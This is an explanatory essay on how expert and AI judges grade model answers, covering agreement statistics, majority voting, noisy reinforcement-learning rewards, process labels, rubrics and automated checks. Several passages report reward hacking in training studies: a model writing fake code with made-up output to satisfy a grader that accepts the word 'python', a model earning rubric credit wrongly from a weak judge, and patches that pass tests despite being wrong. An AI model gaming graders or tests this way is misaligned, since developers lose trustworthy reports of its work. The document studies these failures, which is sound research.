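Experts can often tell which questions are beyond them, so they need a way to decline. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026), three biomedical experts could choose the label "cannot assess" and did so in 16 of 462 judgments on a shared set of claims. A declined answer should go to another expert.

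The experts should then judge independently. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, two experts who had not helped write the tasks labelled each record without seeing each other's decisions or the AI judge's. The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) also hides which AI system produced the work and has experts quote the evidence for each label, so others can check their reasons.

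Studies settle disagreements between experts in several ways. The experts in *ParanoiaEval* discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus, which risks favoring the more stubborn of the two. For this reason, Chen and colleagues send deadlocks to a neutral expert. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, a third expert reads both explanations and the original material, and the researchers keep the original labels as well as the final one. The original labels are needed to work out later how often the experts disagreed.

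The last step is to re-audit a random sample that includes items on which the judges agreed. Chen and colleagues send back only disputed items, which saves expert time but leaves errors shared by the judges uncorrected. Suppose two judges agree on 91% of items. If their errors are independent, about one in 400 of the agreed verdicts is wrong, and an audit of 200 agreed items that caught every error would probably find none or one. If 6% of all items contain an error that neither judge can see, about one in 15 of the agreed verdicts is wrong, and the same audit would probably find about 14.

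### When agreement is too low

Dorm and Vesterbacka work for Redpine, a company that gives AI models access to scientific literature. They wanted to find out whether an AI judge could decide if an answer states a required claim, contradicts it or does not address it, so they had three experts make these judgments on AI answers. Before the experts began, Dorm and Vesterbacka set minimum levels of agreement among them, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.53 on whether an answer stated a claim, where the minimum was 0.80, and 0.49 on the choice among all three labels, where the minimum was 0.667.

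Dorm and Vesterbacka drew no conclusion about whether the AI judge was good enough, although it matched the experts' majority verdict on 90% of claims. The judge also agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, and it passed a standard test for replacing human annotators. But that test gets easier to pass as the humans disagree more, so Dorm and Vesterbacka did not treat a pass as proof of quality.

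Poor matching of experts to questions may partly explain the low agreement. All three experts labelled the same 22 questions, which came from a pool covering cardiology, sepsis, immunology and neuroimmunology, so some experts were probably working outside their own fields. Alpha was 0.75 for sepsis but only 0.20 for immunology, though the immunology figure is based on just 16 claims. Many disagreements were about whether an answer had stated a claim or failed to address it, and clearer instructions might have prevented some of them.

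### Majority voting

Suppose three judges each err with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three judges err independently, taking the majority verdict lowers a 5% individual error rate to 0.7%, but lowers a 35% rate only to 28%. Voting therefore removes a larger share of errors when the judges are already good, and it adds errors when each judge is wrong more than half the time. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* accepted 55.6% of GPT-4's wrong answers, and a majority of three such clinicians would accept 58%.

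A developer can get the same result as a three-judge majority vote with fewer verdicts by asking two judges first and a third only when they disagree. If each judge errs independently on 5% of answers, this takes about 2.1 verdicts per answer instead of three. Replacing the third judge with a perfect adjudicator would correct errors only on answers where the first two disagree. If those two each err 35% of the time, they will both be wrong on about 12% of answers, which the adjudicator will never see.

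Shared errors limit how much combining verdicts can reduce the error rate. If no judge can see the error in 6% of items and each errs independently on 5% of the rest, a majority of three is still wrong 6.7% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring this below 6%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty training rewards, cites an experiment in which nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. There is no such estimate for credentialed experts, though they can share errors too.

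### The same judge with a better model

The judge in the earlier example catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The table shows the results when this judge reads 1,000 answers from a weaker model and 1,000 from a stronger one.

| | 20% of answers wrong | 4% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 140 | 28 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected | 40 | 48 |
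| Right answers accepted | 760 | 912 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 22% | 63% |

With the better model, the judge's overall accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but most of its rejections are now mistaken. Accepting every answer would be right 96% of the time. The judge is still useful because only 1.3% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with 4% of all answers, but a developer can no longer assume that a rejected answer is wrong.

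The obvious remedy is to have a second judge review the rejections, since there are only 76. If an answer counts as wrong only when an equally good judge independently rejects it too, the share of final rejections that are mistaken falls to 11%. However, the second judge will also accept some wrong answers that the first rejected, so about 2.1% of the accepted answers will be wrong instead of 1.3%. A more careful second judge would lower both error rates.

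This example assumes that the judge is as good at catching the stronger model's mistakes as the weaker model's, which may be too optimistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers caught by AI checkers without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. If an expert's catch rate also fell to 17%, and 4% of all answers were wrong, about 3.5% of the accepted answers would still be wrong and 88% of the rejections would be mistaken.

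In the same study, the checkers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If experts follow a similar pattern, a developer who discards every rejected answer will lose many correct solutions to hard problems, which are probably the most useful ones to train on.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose that an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the false acceptance rate is e0 and the false rejection rate is e1, a right answer earns 1 − e1 on average and a wrong one earns e0. The gap between them is

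(1 − e1) − e0 = 1 − e0 − e1

For the judge in the table, e0 is 0.30 and e1 is 0.05, so the gap is 0.65, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. For the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*, the gap would be 0.36.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training with random errors of this kind. In their mathematical model, wrong answers gradually disappear if the gap is positive and become dominant if it is negative, while at zero the model being trained drifts. Errors that leave the gap positive slow learning but don't change where it ends. Their experiments on programming tasks showed the same change of direction at zero. But real training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi found that, with a gap of 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0% when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8% for error-free rewards.

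How a developer combines verdicts changes the gap. With three independent judges like the one in the table, a majority vote widens it from 0.65 to 0.78. Rejecting an answer whenever any of the three objects widens it to 0.83, because so few wrong answers are accepted. But this rule also rejects 14% of right answers, so it would be a poor way to score a model on a test. Answers that judges decline to rate should be left out, because counting them as rejections shrinks the gap. If judges decline one answer in ten at random, a gap of 0.65 falls to 0.585.

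False rejections also interfere with training on questions the model has already mastered. When every answer in a group is correct and earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. But a judge who rejects 5% of correct answers will reject at least one answer in more than half of all-correct groups of 16, and training will then push the model away from that correct answer. If the rejections are random, most of these pushes should cancel out over time.

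Judging errors that favour convincing wrong answers are more dangerous, because they can reverse the training signal even when the average gap between right and wrong answers is large. Suppose that 30% of a model's wrong answers are convincing, and the judge accepts 96% of those but fewer than 2% of the others. The false acceptance rate is still about 30% and the gap is still about 0.65. Yet a convincing wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.96 and a right one receives 0.95, so training does not favour the right one. Training does remove the unconvincing wrong answers, so convincing ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Once all the wrong answers are convincing, the gap is slightly negative.

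### Why the experiments disagree

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same happened with a grader that rejected right answers written in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Predictable false acceptances did much more damage. One grader accepted any answer close enough to the right number. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving. An expert who checks only whether an answer looks about right could have a similar effect. Another grader accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model began writing imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.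 Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even when the grader starts with a very low false acceptance rate, so measuring the rate before training isn't enough.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, had a more reassuring result. They trained a model to write short programs and sometimes reversed the reward for every answer in a group. When they reversed rewards in 20% of groups, the final score was within one percentage point of the score without errors. At 30%, it was about two points lower. The test had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the 20% result includes a loss of nearly three points. They also trained a model on GPQA questions and tested it on the Diamond subset. It scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after training with correct rewards, and 60.3% after training with rewards reversed in 30% of groups, but they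 ran each version only once.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Other researchers had used supposedly wrong answer keys to show that models can learn from bad data. Zhu and Kang re-examined those keys and found that 16.4% were right. With those removed, a model trained only on wrong keys scored nine points lower on a mathematics test than one trained on correct keys.

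Much of the conflict comes from differences in the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a question, so a correct reward on one pass could offset a mistaken one on an earlier pass. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys came from the model's own earlier mistakes and stayed the same throughout, so training repeatedly rewarded the model for errors it already tended to make. A stored expert verdict also stays the same each time the model sees it, so an expert's errors probably resemble Zhu and Kang's more than Plesner's. They would be especially harmful if experts were convinced by the same wrong answers that the model tends to write.

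Zhu and Kang also studied human errors, using 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with code meant to answer them. One researcher proposed each correction, a second checked it, and a third helped resolve any disagreement. They corrected 372 examples (62%). Across five models, accuracy was between 5.7% and 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. BIRD is a much worse case than a typical set of expert verdicts because so many of its examples were faulty. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, making 10% of the answer keys wrong lowered scores by about 1.5 points.

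Even common natural errors don't always do harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used ordinary software tests, which let some incorrect programs through. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but training did not make such programs more common. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training score by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. The model may not have found a reliable way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

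Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, which fits these results well. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Their review also covers rewards that a computer calculates, so it offers only indirect evidence about expert verdicts.

If a developer knows the error rates, it can try to correct for them. For a reward r of 0 or 1, the standard correction is

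corrected reward = (r − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

With e0 = 0.30 and e1 = 0.05, an acceptance becomes worth 1.08 and a rejection −0.46, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found that correcting for known error rates improved training. They estimated the false rejection rate by having a second checker review rejections, and developers could estimate experts' false rejection rates the same way. But when Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections with the true error rates, it didn't help, because errors in their data depended on the question and a single correction can't fix the questions that a judge nearly always gets wrong.

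### Labels for individual steps

Labeling each step can reward the sound part of a failed solution, but it also gives experts many more chances to be wrong. To avoid this, developers often generate the labels automatically. They have a model continue the solution several times from a given step, and they label the step good if enough continuations reach the right answer.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains why labeling a step by whether the model's continuations succeed can produce errors in both directions. The model may correct a bad step later, so the bad step is labeled good, or it may make a mistake after a sound step, so the sound step is labeled bad. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps labeled good despite very few successful continuations affect training like bad steps mislabeled as good.

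Human labels seem to be more useful per example than automated ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared checkers trained on labels from people, from an AI judge and from repeated continuations. The checker trained on 264,000 human labels was best at finding errors, ahead of one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by an AI judge. The checker trained on labels from continuations came last despite having the most data. When the checkers instead had to pick the best of several solutions, those trained on human and AI labels did about equally well, with average scores of 64.9 and 65.3.

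The human labels came from PRM800K, in which about 20% of labels are wrong, according to Gupta and Joshi. A checker can therefore learn a lot from quite faulty labels, perhaps because many of the mistakes are scattered. If annotators consistently missed the same kind of gap, a checker trained on their labels would probably miss it too, and a model trained against that checker could learn to leave such gaps.

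### More time, rubrics or machine checks

With more time, an expert may find an error that several hurried judges would all miss. If a longer look raised the catch rate of the judge in the table from 70% to 90%, the reward gap would widen from 0.65 to 0.85. That is a larger gap than a majority vote of three quick judges achieves, even when their errors are independent. One longer look would also cost less than three quick ones if it took less than three times as long as each. Developers could save more by choosing which answers get the extra time. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped a model's training from collapsing when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

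Occasional careful checks may not be enough if the model has found a weakness in the ordinary judge. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader at every tenth training step, models that had stopped improving began to learn again, but more slowly. To prevent a collapse, they had to use the perfect grader at every second step, and even then the model kept exploiting the weakness.

Rubrics replace one broad verdict with many narrow ones. In Wang, Jung and colleagues' *ProfBench* (2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task and then marked whether a model's report met each one. A task took 10 to 20 hours. When two other people with the same expertise marked a sample of 1,127 items, kappa was 0.912, far above the agreement in most of the studies of whole answers or arguments. But high agreement on whether a report mentions a particular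 risk doesn't show that the risk was worth mentioning. Much of the difficult judgment goes into writing the criteria, and reviewers flagged 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage.

A model can also satisfy a rubric without getting better. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model for medicine with a weak AI judge applying the rubric. Among the criteria the model newly earned credit for, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge prevented this growth, but other judges comparing the answers without the rubric still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. In that case the criteria are at fault, so a more accurate judge won't solve the problem.

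Automated checks are easy to repeat and aren't affected by fatigue. Programs that compare a final answer with a key rarely accept a wrong one, but they reject about 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions, usually because the answer is in an unexpected form. Software tests, by contrast, can accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of a sample of programming tasks, an AI attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. An expert's time may do more good improving these tests than judging answers, since a better test applies to every later answer.

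Lean, a stricter machine check, can be useful even without an answer key. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's most common answer to a problem counted as correct only if a Lean proof supported it. Training on those rewards gave an average score of 35.40 on nine tests, almost the same as the 35.56 from training on the real answers. The program that translated the answers into Lean made mistakes, and about 15% of what the system approved was wrong. Most medical and legal questions can't be translated into Lean, so developers will have to keep relying on careful experts and good rubrics for those.
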